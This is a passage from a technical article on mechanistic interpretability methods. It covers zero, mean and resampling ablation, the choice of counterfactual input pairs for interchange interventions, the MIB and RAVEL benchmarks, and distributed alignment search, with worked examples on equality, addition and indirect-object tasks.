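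A better rule, read off the weights, calls the cell True if its sum is zero and False if its sum is positive. This works for the mean, but it too fails for positive sums below about a millionth, where $\varepsilon$ begins to matter. A researcher who can read such a rule off the weights also already knows most of what they hoped to learn from the ablation.

### The share of matching pairs sets the scores

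Let $p$ be the proportion of inputs whose first pair matches. Accuracy is then $p$ under zero ablation, $1-p$ under mean ablation, $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ under independent resampling, and the larger of $p$ and $1-p$ under the best constant. With three equally common shapes, $p$ is 1/3.

The notebook uses twenty shapes. If all combinations were equally common, $p$ would be 1/20, and the same weights would score 5% under zero ablation, 95% under mean ablation and 90.5% under independent resampling. Judged by the accuracy lost, the cell would seem nearly essential under zero ablation and almost unimportant under mean ablation. If half of the first pairs matched, all four baselines would score 50%, even though zero and mean ablation would still produce opposite answers on every input.

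The two results for sources chosen by their value do not depend on $p$. No answers are right when the source flips $Y_1$, and all are right when it preserves $Y_1$.

### Adding a constant and taking it away again

Zero has a meaning in this network only because of how Geiger and colleagues chose to encode a match. Suppose we add 1 to each of the four units after the first layer computes them, and subtract it again where the second layer reads them. We can do the subtraction by changing only the second layer's biases, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted inputs. The second layer then computes exactly what it did before, so all 81 answers stay the same. The algorithm is still an abstraction of the network, with each realised activation moved up by 1 and its meaning unchanged. A matching pair now produces (1, 1, 1, 1).

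Writing zeros into the altered cell has a new effect. The second layer subtracts 1 from each zero and arrives at $s = -4$, a negative distance. In the output formula, $\max(s-t,0)$ and $\max(s,0)$ are both zero, which leaves

$$o = (t + 4) - (1-\varepsilon)t = 4 + \varepsilon t$$

This is positive whatever the second pair is, so the network always answers False, as if one pair matched and the other did not. The answer is right for 36 of the 81 inputs, an accuracy of 4/9. The output is more than two million times as large as any positive output in an ordinary run.

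No fixed value of $Y_1$ produces this behaviour. With $Y_1$ = True, the algorithm's answer is True whenever the second pair matches, and with $Y_1$ = False, it is True whenever the second pair doesn't match. The problem is visible only in the individual answers, which no longer depend on the second pair. Accuracy doesn't reveal it, because setting $Y_1$ to True at random two-thirds of the time also gives an expected accuracy of 4/9. The result doesn't count against the algorithm, since no input to the altered network produces zeros in this cell and $\pi$ assigns them no value.

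The direction of the shift matters too. If we subtract 1 from each unit and add it back in the next layer, writing zeros gives $s = 4$. The second layer responds as it would to a large distance between the first two shapes, and accuracy is 2/3. So three networks that give identical answers on every input have zero-ablation accuracies of 1/3, 4/9 and 2/3.

The other five results do not change. The mean activation, a copied activation and the best constant are each 1 higher than before, and the next layer subtracts the 1. Wang and colleagues had a related concern about zero ablation in GPT-2 small, that later components might rely on a head's average activation as an implicit bias term. The second layer of the shifted network relies on the added constant in this way.

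In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) used the same construction on the input of an image classifier. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then made a second version for values from −1 to 0 by changing only the first layer's biases. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy. Saliency methods estimate how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's output. One of them, integrated gradients, measures contributions relative to a reference image that the researcher chooses. With an all-zero reference, it gave different explanations for the two networks. With a black reference, in which every pixel has the lowest value in the data, the explanations were identical because the reference shifted with the data.

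Kindermans and colleagues could also make the black-image reference fail by adding a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant. A reference with the same value at every pixel cannot match a shift that varies between pixels. Mean ablation is unaffected by any shift that is the same for every input, because each unit's mean is computed separately and moves by the same amount as the unit.

### A change that affects only the mean

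Changes elsewhere in the network can still affect the result of mean ablation. The original network has four idle units in its second hidden layer, and we can use three of them to compute $\max(h_1+h_3,0)$, $\max(h_1-h_3,0)$ and $\max(h_3-h_1,0)$, where $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the first and third units of the cell. The first of these minus the other two equals twice the smaller of $h_1$ and $h_3$. This difference is zero on every real input, because $h_1$ and $h_3$ are never both positive, so we can multiply it by 10 and add it to $o$ without changing any answer.

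Under mean ablation, however, both units are 0.332, and the addition raises $o$ by 6.64. This outweighs the −2.00 from before, so the network always answers False, and accuracy falls from 2/3 to 4/9. Zero ablation still scores 1/3, and the best constant still scores 2/3 because the activation of a non-matching pair is still an available choice. Swapping the whole cell also gives the same results as before, since it writes in only activations that some input has produced.

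## Which counterfactual inputs a circuit claim calls for

In the hierarchical equality network, only sources chosen by their value of $Y_1$ gave a result that did not depend on how often the shapes matched. To choose sources this way, a researcher has to work out what the hypothesised algorithm and other hypotheses predict for each base-source pair.

### What a pair of inputs can test

Suppose the claim is that a certain location in the network carries a variable $X$ of an algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. Write $X(s)$ for the value of $X$ on the source $s$. After a swap from $s$ into the base $b$, the network should output

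$$\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)$$

which is the algorithm's answer on $b$ with $X$ set to $X(s)$.

The claim covers every value of $X$, so the sources must supply all of them. The bases should vary too, because a network might respond correctly when $X$ goes from 0 to 1 but not when it goes from 1 to 0.

Some pairs should differ in $X$ and share everything else that matters to the answer. The output should then change in the predicted way. Other pairs should agree on $X$ and differ in everything else, and then the output should stay the same. If it changes, the location carries something besides $X$ that affects the answer. (Causal scrubbing, another way of testing circuit claims, relies on swaps between inputs with the same value.)

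A location can pass an interchange test for the wrong reason on two kinds of input pair. If the base and the source agree on $X$, the predicted answer is the base's own, so a location that has no effect on the output passes. If they differ only in $X$, the predicted answer is the source's own, so a location that holds the final answer passes. The most informative pairs have a predicted answer that differs from both the base's and the source's.

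Input pairs for which the hypothesis predicts no change in output also inflate interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If they make up 60% of the test set, a location that has no effect on the output scores 60%. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting IIA separately for pairs with and without a predicted change.

A rival hypothesis might say that the same location carries a variable $X'$ of another algorithm $\mathcal{H}'$. A pair can separate the two hypotheses only if

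$$\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) \neq \mathcal{H}'_{X' \leftarrow X'(s)}(b)$$

However many other pairs the network passes, they give no reason to prefer one hypothesis to the other.

### A carry variable in two-digit addition

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables in language models, tests whether models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The algorithm adds the ones digits, and the last digit of that sum becomes the last digit of the answer. The variable $X_{\text{Carry}}$ is 1 if the sum is 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus $X_{\text{Carry}}$.

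Suppose the base input is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry because 7 + 4 = 11, and the source input is 18 + 11 = 29, which has no carry because 8 + 1 = 9. If we set the base's carry to the source's value of 0, the tens digits give 2 + 6 = 8 and the last digit is still 1, so the network should output 81.

The table shows what the network would output if the location encoded something else. The last column uses the source 21 + 60, which Mueller and colleagues list as the counterfactual that changes the carry in 27 + 64.

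| What the location carries | Output with source 18 + 11 | Output with source 21 + 60 |
|---|---|---|
| The carry | 81 | 81 |
| Nothing relevant | 91 | 91 |
| The complete answer | 29 | 81 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 21 | 81 |
| The last digit of the answer | 99 | 91 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 89 | 81 |
| The sum of the tens digits | 31 | 91 |

The source 21 + 60 cannot distinguish the carry from anything that changes along with it, such as the tens digit of the answer, although it looks like the cleaner test because it keeps the addends' tens digits and the answer's last digit. The source 18 + 11 gives a different output for each of the seven possibilities.

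One pair is not enough, because it tests only the removal of a carry. The base 23 + 14 with the source 27 + 64 tests adding one, and the answer should change from 37 to 47. The base 27 + 64 and the source 35 + 19 both have a carry, so the answer should stay 91.

If the claim also names a location for the last digit of the answer, it predicts what happens when each variable comes from a different source. If the base is 23 + 14, the carry comes from 27 + 64 and the last digit comes from 12 + 33, the network should output 45. Copying both variables from 27 + 64 would give 41, and copying both from 12 + 33 would give 35. Swapping one location at a time leaves the other with the base's activation, so it cannot show that the two still work when neither matches the base.

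Mueller and colleagues ran the carry test on Llama-3.1 8B. They kept only pairs in which the model got both inputs right, so that a failed swap would not just reflect a failure to add. They searched for the carry using distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation vector represents a variable. With sources like 21 + 60, the swaps seemed to work at the last token in the middle layers, but with random sources they failed completely. They conclude that this location probably represents the tens digit of the answer, which always changes with the carry in the first set of pairs.

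Their main score averages over both sets. A location that held everything but the last digit of the answer would pass all the carry-changing pairs. If all digits were equally common, it would also pass about 7% of the random pairs, for an average of roughly 53%. DAS averaged 54% across the layers of Llama-3.1 and scored 65% at the best layer, so the average alone is weak evidence for a carry variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, have since found spurious alignments in two-digit addition as well.

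### Name and position in the indirect object task

In the IOI task, the S-Inhibition Heads send later heads a signal about which name to avoid. The signal could identify the repeated name itself or its position as the first or second name in the sentence. On most prompts, both kinds of signal indicate the same name, so a researcher needs source inputs chosen to distinguish them. The table shows some of Mueller and colleagues' variants of a prompt about Nick and John at a car dealership, which ends with "Nick offered a nail to".

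| Names in order | Repeated name | Its position | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick, John, Nick (base) | Nick | First | John |
| John, Nick, Nick | Nick | Second | John |
| John, Nick, John | John | First | Nick |
| Nick, John, John | John | Second | Nick |
| Nick, John, Bob | None | None | None |

Reversing the first two names changes only the position. Changing only the final name, from Nick to John, changes both the name and the position, because John comes second. To change the name but keep the position, a researcher has to make both edits.

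Wang and colleagues used swaps of this kind in GPT-2 small and found that both signals matter. Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment on four S-Inhibition Heads and fitted a linear model,

$$\Delta = 0.048 + 0.768\,T + 2.005\,P$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. $T$ is 1 if the name signal matches the base and −1 if it points to the other name, and $P$ does the same for position. Without an intervention, the model gives $\Delta$ = 2.8.

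Copying only the position from "John, Nick, Nick" should give −1.2, so GPT-2 should prefer Nick. The heads now signal that the second name is the one to avoid, and in the base that name is John. This is a strong test because the right answer to both the base and the source is John.

Copying only the name from "John, Nick, John" should give a $\Delta$ of 1.3. GPT-2 should still prefer John, so a test that recorded only the top answer would detect no change. For this reason, the pairs and the measure need to be chosen together, and Mueller and colleagues score this task by the squared error in $\Delta$ rather than by IIA.

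They then looked for a separate location for each variable. The best assignment of whole heads put position in three heads and the name in the fourth, with mean squared errors of 2.45 for position and 2.82 for the name. DAS reduced these to 2.20 and 2.08, but the typical error on a single prompt was still about 1.5. Changing the position should shift $\Delta$ by 4.0, well above that error, but changing the name should shift it by only 1.5. The evidence is therefore stronger for a separate position variable than for a separate name variable.

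A further check would use two sources at once. Taking the position from "John, Nick, Nick" and the name from "John, Nick, John" should give −2.7, the same result as taking both from "Nick, John, John". If the results differed, the location of one variable would probably also hold part of the other.

If the "repeated name" variable can only have names as values, the three-name prompt "Nick, John, Bob" gives it no value, and the algorithm makes no prediction about the swap. A researcher can add the value "none", but must then say what the algorithm does when "none" is swapped into a base prompt that mentions Nick twice. With no name to discard, both Nick and John remain, so one natural extension predicts a tie, with $\Delta$ near zero, but this adds to the hypothesis.

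A yes-or-no variable for whether any name occurs twice has the value "no" on the three-name prompt, so the prompt is a good source for testing where GPT-2 detects repetition. It cannot show whether the heads use the repeated name or its position, because it removes both.

### Circuits and variables in the MIB benchmark

Mueller and colleagues specify the counterfactual inputs for every example in their benchmark because they think these inputs largely define the task. For instance, if the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, a circuit has to rank the indirect object above a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object.

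Their benchmark has two tracks. In the circuit track, researchers submit the components or connections they consider important. The evaluation overwrites everything else with activations from the counterfactual input and measures how well the behaviour is preserved at several circuit sizes. For IOI, the counterfactual is the three-name prompt. The evaluation does not test a proposed algorithm, so a good score shows that a set of connections is sufficient relative to that counterfactual, but not what any of them represents.

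In the causal-variable track, researchers submit a location for a named variable, and the evaluation compares the network's output with the algorithm's after each swap. One task uses multiple-choice questions such as "Salmon meat is pink. What color is salmon meat?", with the options A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. pink. The hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. A source input can have "pink" in third place, the letters E, Z, F and L in place of the originals, or both.

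| Change in the source | Output if the location carries the position | Output if it carries the letter |
|---|---|---|
| "Pink" moves to third place | C | C |
| New letters | D | L |
| Both | C | F |

A source input that only moves the answer cannot separate position from letter. The benchmark averages over all three kinds of source, so a location that held only the letter would still pass a third of the tests for position. DAS scored far higher on position, from 91% to 100% at the best layer of each of three models.

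Another task asks for a city's country, continent or language. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute the researcher is trying to swap, so the output should change. The other half ask about a different attribute, so the output should stay the same. Swapping a whole activation vector does badly on this test because it replaces every attribute at once. In Gemma-2 2B, it averaged 49% across layers for the country, compared with 57% for DAS.

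*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that the BlackboxNLP workshop ran using the benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. The best entries combined importance scores from several existing methods or discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. One of the two metrics averages the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes. For IOI in GPT-2 small, existing methods had already reduced this gap to 0.02 or 0.03, and the best entries also reached 0.02.

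One team entered two methods in the variable track, both adding a non-linear step to DAS. In Llama-3.1, the average score for the variable for a city's country rose from 58% to 70%. For the carry variable, the only entry scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, so even the gains need further checks.

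The contrast between the tracks fits the difference in what they test. Many sets of connections can preserve a behaviour, and better search methods keep finding good ones, whereas a variable may not exist in the network at all, in which case no search should find it. The carry result is consistent with this explanation, although Mueller and colleagues also consider it possible that the models encode the carry in a form their methods cannot detect.

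### The same alignment can score 50% or 100%

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. They ask what it would mean if 70% of swaps succeeded, since the algorithm might be mostly right or might be a completely misleading account of the network.

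Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, give an example in which the score has a precise explanation. They trained GPT-2 small to compute

$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ are simple comparisons between tokens, such as whether two of them are the same. They then used DAS to look for the final answer, $o_5$, and found a location in the seventh layer where IIA was about 0.78.

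To see where the swaps failed, they drew a graph with one node per input. They connected two inputs if swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer, then searched for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs were connected. The main group consisted of inputs where $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is false. On these inputs $o_5$ equals $o_3$, so a location that carries only $o_3$ appears to carry the final answer. A separate search found $o_3$ at that location.

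The score of 0.78 is close to what this explanation implies. If the location carries $o_3$, a swap gives the wrong answer only when $o_3$ is false in the source and $o_1 \wedge o_2$ differs between the base and the source. If the three comparisons are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{3}{8} = \tfrac{3}{16}$ of pairs, so IIA would be about 81%. IIA would be 100% if the bases and sources came only from the main group, and 50% if every pair differed in $o_1 \wedge o_2$.

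Inputs for which $o_1 \wedge o_2$ is true form a second group with high accuracy, but this accuracy means little because the answer is always true in that group, so no swap within it should change the answer. A similar problem affects Li and colleagues' experiment on the languages of cities in Llama-3.1. Overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping English for English should change nothing, so a location with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the location does not represent language in general.

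Their third experiment is more convincing. Gemma-2 2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions, but swaps worked well among questions about the first three statements and the last one. Because these positions have different values, the hypothesis does predict that swapping between them changes the answer. On new prompts that asked about these positions, IIA was 90%.

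If different algorithms fit different inputs, a researcher can combine them. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and tested whether each layer carried the separate numbers, the sum of two of them or the total. Early layers carried the separate numbers and the last layer carried the total, but in the layers between, no partial sum fitted all inputs. They assigned each input to the algorithm that fitted it best, and inputs that none fitted to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network produces the right answer.

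Accuracy trades off against coverage, since assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but no explanation. In a second task, on Boolean logic, single algorithms covered at most half of the 64 inputs at 100% IIA, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the search chose the groups using the same swaps that determined their accuracy. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by training a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

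### Sampling pairs and searching for disagreements

Because IIA is an average over pairs, researchers should report how they drew the pairs along with the score. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines the score as an expectation over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. If each variable is swapped with probability 0.1, the score measures agreement under mild disturbance, whereas a probability of 0.5 makes the disturbance much more severe, so the two scores support different claims.

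A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of pairs needed to estimate the score to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$$n \geq \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence, the bound gives 4,612 pairs. It assumes that the researcher fixes $n$ in advance. Researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

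Researchers may also want to concentrate on pairs that resemble earlier failures. This finds counterexamples faster but biases the average. To correct the bias, Asiaee keeps drawing some pairs from the original distribution and weights each result to offset how much more or less likely the new sampling made that pair. The average then still estimates the original score.

Statistical precision does not help if the input pairs cannot separate the hypotheses. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for finding pairs that can. It starts with a set of candidate explanations that all fit the observed data. At each step it picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, runs it on the network and discards the candidates that were wrong. It stops when no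 permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates. If the true explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate makes the same predictions as the true one for all permitted interventions.

The test networks read images of coloured digits, where colour and shape always went together in the training data. Ordinary test images could not show which of the two a network used, but an average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to determine this. The method's guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the method could certify a false result without warning. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of these failures, which is a good reason to include some random pairs even in a carefully designed test.

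### Redundant causes and joint swaps

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, objects that counterfactual tests systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient for the same effect, as with the Name Movers and their backups in the IOI circuit.

Choosing better sources is not always enough, because some effects appear only when several components are swapped together. Suppose three heads each hold a copy of a yes-or-no variable and a later layer follows the majority. Swapping one head never changes the output, whichever value the source has, so each head appears to have no effect. Swapping two heads, using sources with the opposite value, changes the output every time.

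Causal abstraction can describe this network correctly if a researcher either puts all three heads in one cell and always swaps them together, or gives each head its own variable and writes the majority vote into the algorithm. Under the second description, single swaps should have no effect and double swaps should have one. The false claim that all three heads are idle passes every single-swap test but fails the double-swap tests, so it violates the commuting condition, which requires it to pass both.

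Joint swaps reveal redundancy only if someone thinks to swap the right heads together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger groups soon become too numerous to test. Joint swaps can therefore test a hypothesis about redundancy, but using them to search for redundancy that nobody suspects takes a lot of compute.

The benchmark results give some evidence that this matters. On IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, circuits found by measuring the exact effect of swapping each connection by itself had an average faithfulness gap of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for a method that only approximates these effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest that individual effects may not predict well what happens when many connections change together. However, they also ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, and a method that considers many connections at once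 did not perform best overall either.

Mueller raises a related problem, which is that dependence may not carry through a chain of causes. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a swap in a network can change an intermediate variable without changing the output.

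To learn how an intermediate variable arises, a researcher should choose input pairs that change it and measure the variable directly. Mueller did this for a feature in Pythia-70M, a small language model, that helps predict the next number in a list. Earlier work had measured effects only on the output and found nothing that fed into the feature. Measuring the feature's activation revealed a chain in which features that detect particular numbers feed into features for lists of numbers, then features for increasing sequences, and finally the feature itself.

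## Replacing part of an activation with distributed alignment search

Copying a whole activation vector copies every variable it carries, so even a well-chosen source input can change more than a researcher intends. For instance, the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit carry information about both the repeated name and its position. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of a vector carries a given variable, so a researcher can replace only that part.

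### What swapping a whole vector asserts

The MIB task about cities, where whole-vector swaps did badly, comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that separate attributes such as a city's continent and language. A researcher who replaces the vector for Paris with the one for Tokyo to change the continent to Asia may also change the language from French to Japanese. The replacement value has a meaning in the algorithm, but it sets several variables at once.

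RAVEL's score gives equal weight to changing the target attribute and preserving the others, so a swap that transferred every attribute would score about 50%. In Llama2-7B, swapping the whole vector scored 40.5% on entities held out from training and 39.5% on held-out prompt wordings.

Swapping only some of the neurons helps, but a single neuron can contribute to several variables. In the multiple-choice task from the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for a representation of the correct option's position in Gemma-2 2B. Averaged over layers, IIA was 44% for the whole vector, 63% for a learned selection of neurons and 77% for DAS. But whole-vector swaps reached 99% at the best layer of Qwen-2.5 0.5B, presumably because the vector there encoded the position and nothing else that affected the answer.

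### Two variables in two neurons

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers True only if both are 1. The algorithm stores the inputs as $V_1$ and $V_2$ and then combines them. The network stores the same two values in two hidden neurons, but rotated by 20°:

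$$h_1 = 0.940\,x_1 - 0.342\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.342\,x_1 + 0.940\,x_2$$

It answers True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8, which happens only for the input (1, 1), where the sum is 1.88.

Take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), and suppose we want to change $V_1$ alone. The algorithm then has $V_1 = 1$ from the source and $V_2 = 1$ from the base, so the answer should be True. The published weights give these results:

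| What comes from the source | Hidden vector | $V_1$ and $V_2$ after rotating back by 20° | $h_1 + h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.342, 0.940) | 0 and 1 | 0.60 | False |
| The whole vector | (0.940, 0.342) | 1 and 0 | 1.28 | False |
| The first neuron | (0.940, 0.940) | 1.20 and 0.56 | 1.88 | True |
| The first rotated coordinate | (0.598, 1.282) | 1 and 1 | 1.88 | True |

Swapping the whole vector changes both variables and gives the wrong answer. Swapping only the first neuron gives the right answer by luck, since it leaves both variables at values that no input produces. If the source is (1, 1) instead, the same neuron swap gives a sum of 1.54 and the answer False, although the algorithm still outputs True.

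There are 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping the rotated coordinate gives the same output as the algorithm on all 16, and swapping the neuron does so on 15. Swapping the whole vector does so on only 12, no better than leaving the base run untouched.

### Learning the rotation

In a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS finds one by gradient descent. For a vector with $n$ coordinates and a variable $X$, each training step works as follows:

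1. Run the network on a base $b$ and a source $s$, and record their vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ at a chosen layer and token.
2. Rotate both vectors with an orthogonal matrix $Q$.
3. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it in place of $h_b$, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer on $b$ when $X$ has its value from $s$, and adjust $Q$ to reduce the difference.

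If $R$ is the matrix made of the first $k$ columns of $Q$, steps 2 to 4 amount to writing in

$$h = h_b + R\,(R^\top h_s - R^\top h_b)$$

Here $R^\top h$ gives the $k$ coordinates of a vector $h$ inside the subspace, and multiplying by $R$ turns a change in those coordinates back into a change in the neurons. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. The training loss is

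$$\mathcal{L}(R) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{N}_{R \leftarrow s}(b),\ \mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}_{R \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output after the swap and $\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b)$ is the algorithm's. The cross-entropy, CE, is large when the network gives a low probability to the algorithm's answer. The network's own weights stay fixed, so training changes only the choice of subspace. The researcher still picks the layer, the token and $k$.

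Rotating an activation with an orthogonal matrix loses no information and keeps the coordinates at right angles, so changing the first $k$ rotated coordinates leaves the others unchanged. The earlier definitions therefore still apply. In the general theory of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the rotated network is an equivalent description of the original, and each cell of the alignment is a group of rotated coordinates instead of a group of neurons.

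### Part source, part base

DAS replaces the activation with a vector whose component in the subspace comes from the source run and whose remaining component comes from the base run. When $k = n$, the formula gives $h = h_s$, which is the ordinary whole-vector swap. With a smaller $k$, the researcher asserts only that $X$ has changed, and other information in the vector can continue to influence the output as it did in the base run.

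Both parts of the mixed vector come from real runs, but there may be no input that produces the whole vector. In the two-neuron example, the input (1, 1) happens to produce it. This isn't guaranteed for a vector with thousands of coordinates, and intervening on a learned subspace can even give the right output through a mechanism unrelated to the variable.

In an ordinary interchange experiment, the researcher states where a variable is and then tests that claim with pairs of base and source inputs. DAS also uses training pairs to find the location, so a poor choice of pairs produces a different hypothesis about where the variable is.

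In the two-neuron network, suppose we look for a single direction that carries $V_1$, using only the eight pairs in which the base and source have the same second input. If we measure each direction by its angle from the true $V_1$ axis towards the $V_2$ axis, every direction between about −6° and 31° gives the right answer on all eight pairs. This range includes the direction that the output neuron reads, at 25°, and a swap along that direction just copies the source's answer. Testing on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal that this direction is wrong. Using all 16 pairs narrows the range to between −6° and 3°, because some sources now differ from the base in $V_2$, and the output must still reflect the base's value.

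RAVEL provides evidence that this happens in a language model. Ordinary DAS trained only on pairs where the target attribute should change, and replacing the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues then added pairs where the prompt asks about a different attribute and the answer should stay the same. This multi-task version raised the score from 56.5% to 60.1% on held-out entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on held-out wordings, and it largely removed the interference between attributes such as continent and time zone.

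Even with better pairs, none of the five supervised methods in the study separated country from language or latitude from longitude. The methods had different training objectives, so a more likely explanation is that the model stores these attributes together, at least at the locations tested.

### The first experiments

The original study tested DAS on the hierarchical equality task, this time with trained weights instead of handmade ones. The inputs were random vectors, and the networks reached perfect accuracy on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues generated 640,000 training examples for each hypothesised algorithm and compared DAS with two ways of assigning variables to whole neurons.

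For the algorithm that computes both equalities, DAS reached an IIA of 100% in the first hidden layer, with 16 neurons and an eight-dimensional subspace for each variable. A search over blocks of neurons reached 60%, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. IIA stayed near 50% for an alternative algorithm in which the network stores the identity of the first object. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the training data, so they are stronger evidence that a good alignment exists than of how well it generalises.

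The second experiment used BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "car" in place of "taxi" in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi". The proposed algorithm records whether the first word implies the second and whether the sentence contains a negation, which reverses the answer. In the ninth layer, DAS found two 256-dimensional subspaces that gave an IIA of 100%, compared with 51% for the closest assignment of neurons.

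Geiger and colleagues then examined what the subspaces encoded by training a second rotation while holding the first one fixed. The subspace for word implication split almost perfectly into two parts that carried the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 98%. So BERT still represented both words at that location, rather than a single yes-or-no value, and a swap that seemed to set only the relation between the words had replaced both of them. In the equality network, the same test for an object's identity reached only about 51%, which suggests that the network stored whether the objects matched and not what they were.

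### Boundless DAS and the size of the subspace

Ordinary DAS requires a separate run for each value of $k$ that a researcher wants to try. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this search by learning the size of the subspace together with the rotation. Their method, Boundless DAS, gives coordinate $i$ of the rotated vector a weight

$$M_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - l}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u - i}{\beta}\right)$$

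where $\sigma$ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and $l$ and $u$ are learned boundaries. Each coordinate becomes a blend, with the share $M_i$ from the source and the remainder from the base. During training, $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, so the weights approach 0 or 1. For the final evaluation, Wu and colleagues round them, which turns the blend into an ordinary subspace swap.

They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions. The prompt told the model to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

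| Intermediate variable | Best IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| That variable, plus whether the price is below the upper limit | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | 60% |
| The pair of limits as a single value | 72% | 60% |

The random-rotation baseline is important for interpreting the IIA of 70%, which is only about 10 points above it. The first two algorithms are 36 to 40 points above their baselines.

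The subspaces also worked on prompts unlike those used in training. After training with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, IIA was 94%, and it was 95% when the limits changed to $2.51 and $5.51. For the algorithm with both comparisons, IIA was still 83% when unrelated text preceded the instructions, or when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Such tests matter because training can fit accidental structure. In a model with random weights, Boundless DAS found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, but their IIA fell to 0% in the same tests.

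In Alpaca, each variable needed only 5–10% of the vector's dimensions. Subspace sizes in later papers vary widely. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used a single dimension. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit sums and selected subspaces of 2,137 and 2,102 dimensions out of 4,096. Replacing half of a vector can transfer much more than the intended variable. Huang and colleagues found that larger subspaces generally changed the target attribute more often but also disturbed other attributes more.

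### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS to decide between two accounts of how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months in a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around that circle. Or it might add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

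Feucht and colleagues trained DAS to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce "December". The best subspaces for months had only eight dimensions. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, IIA was above 95% for both inputs to the calculation. Just after that MLP, it fell by about 80 percentage points for the starting month and reached 100% for the resulting month, which places the calculation in layer 18. Weekdays, hours and ordinary addition showed much the same pattern, although DAS was trained separately for each.

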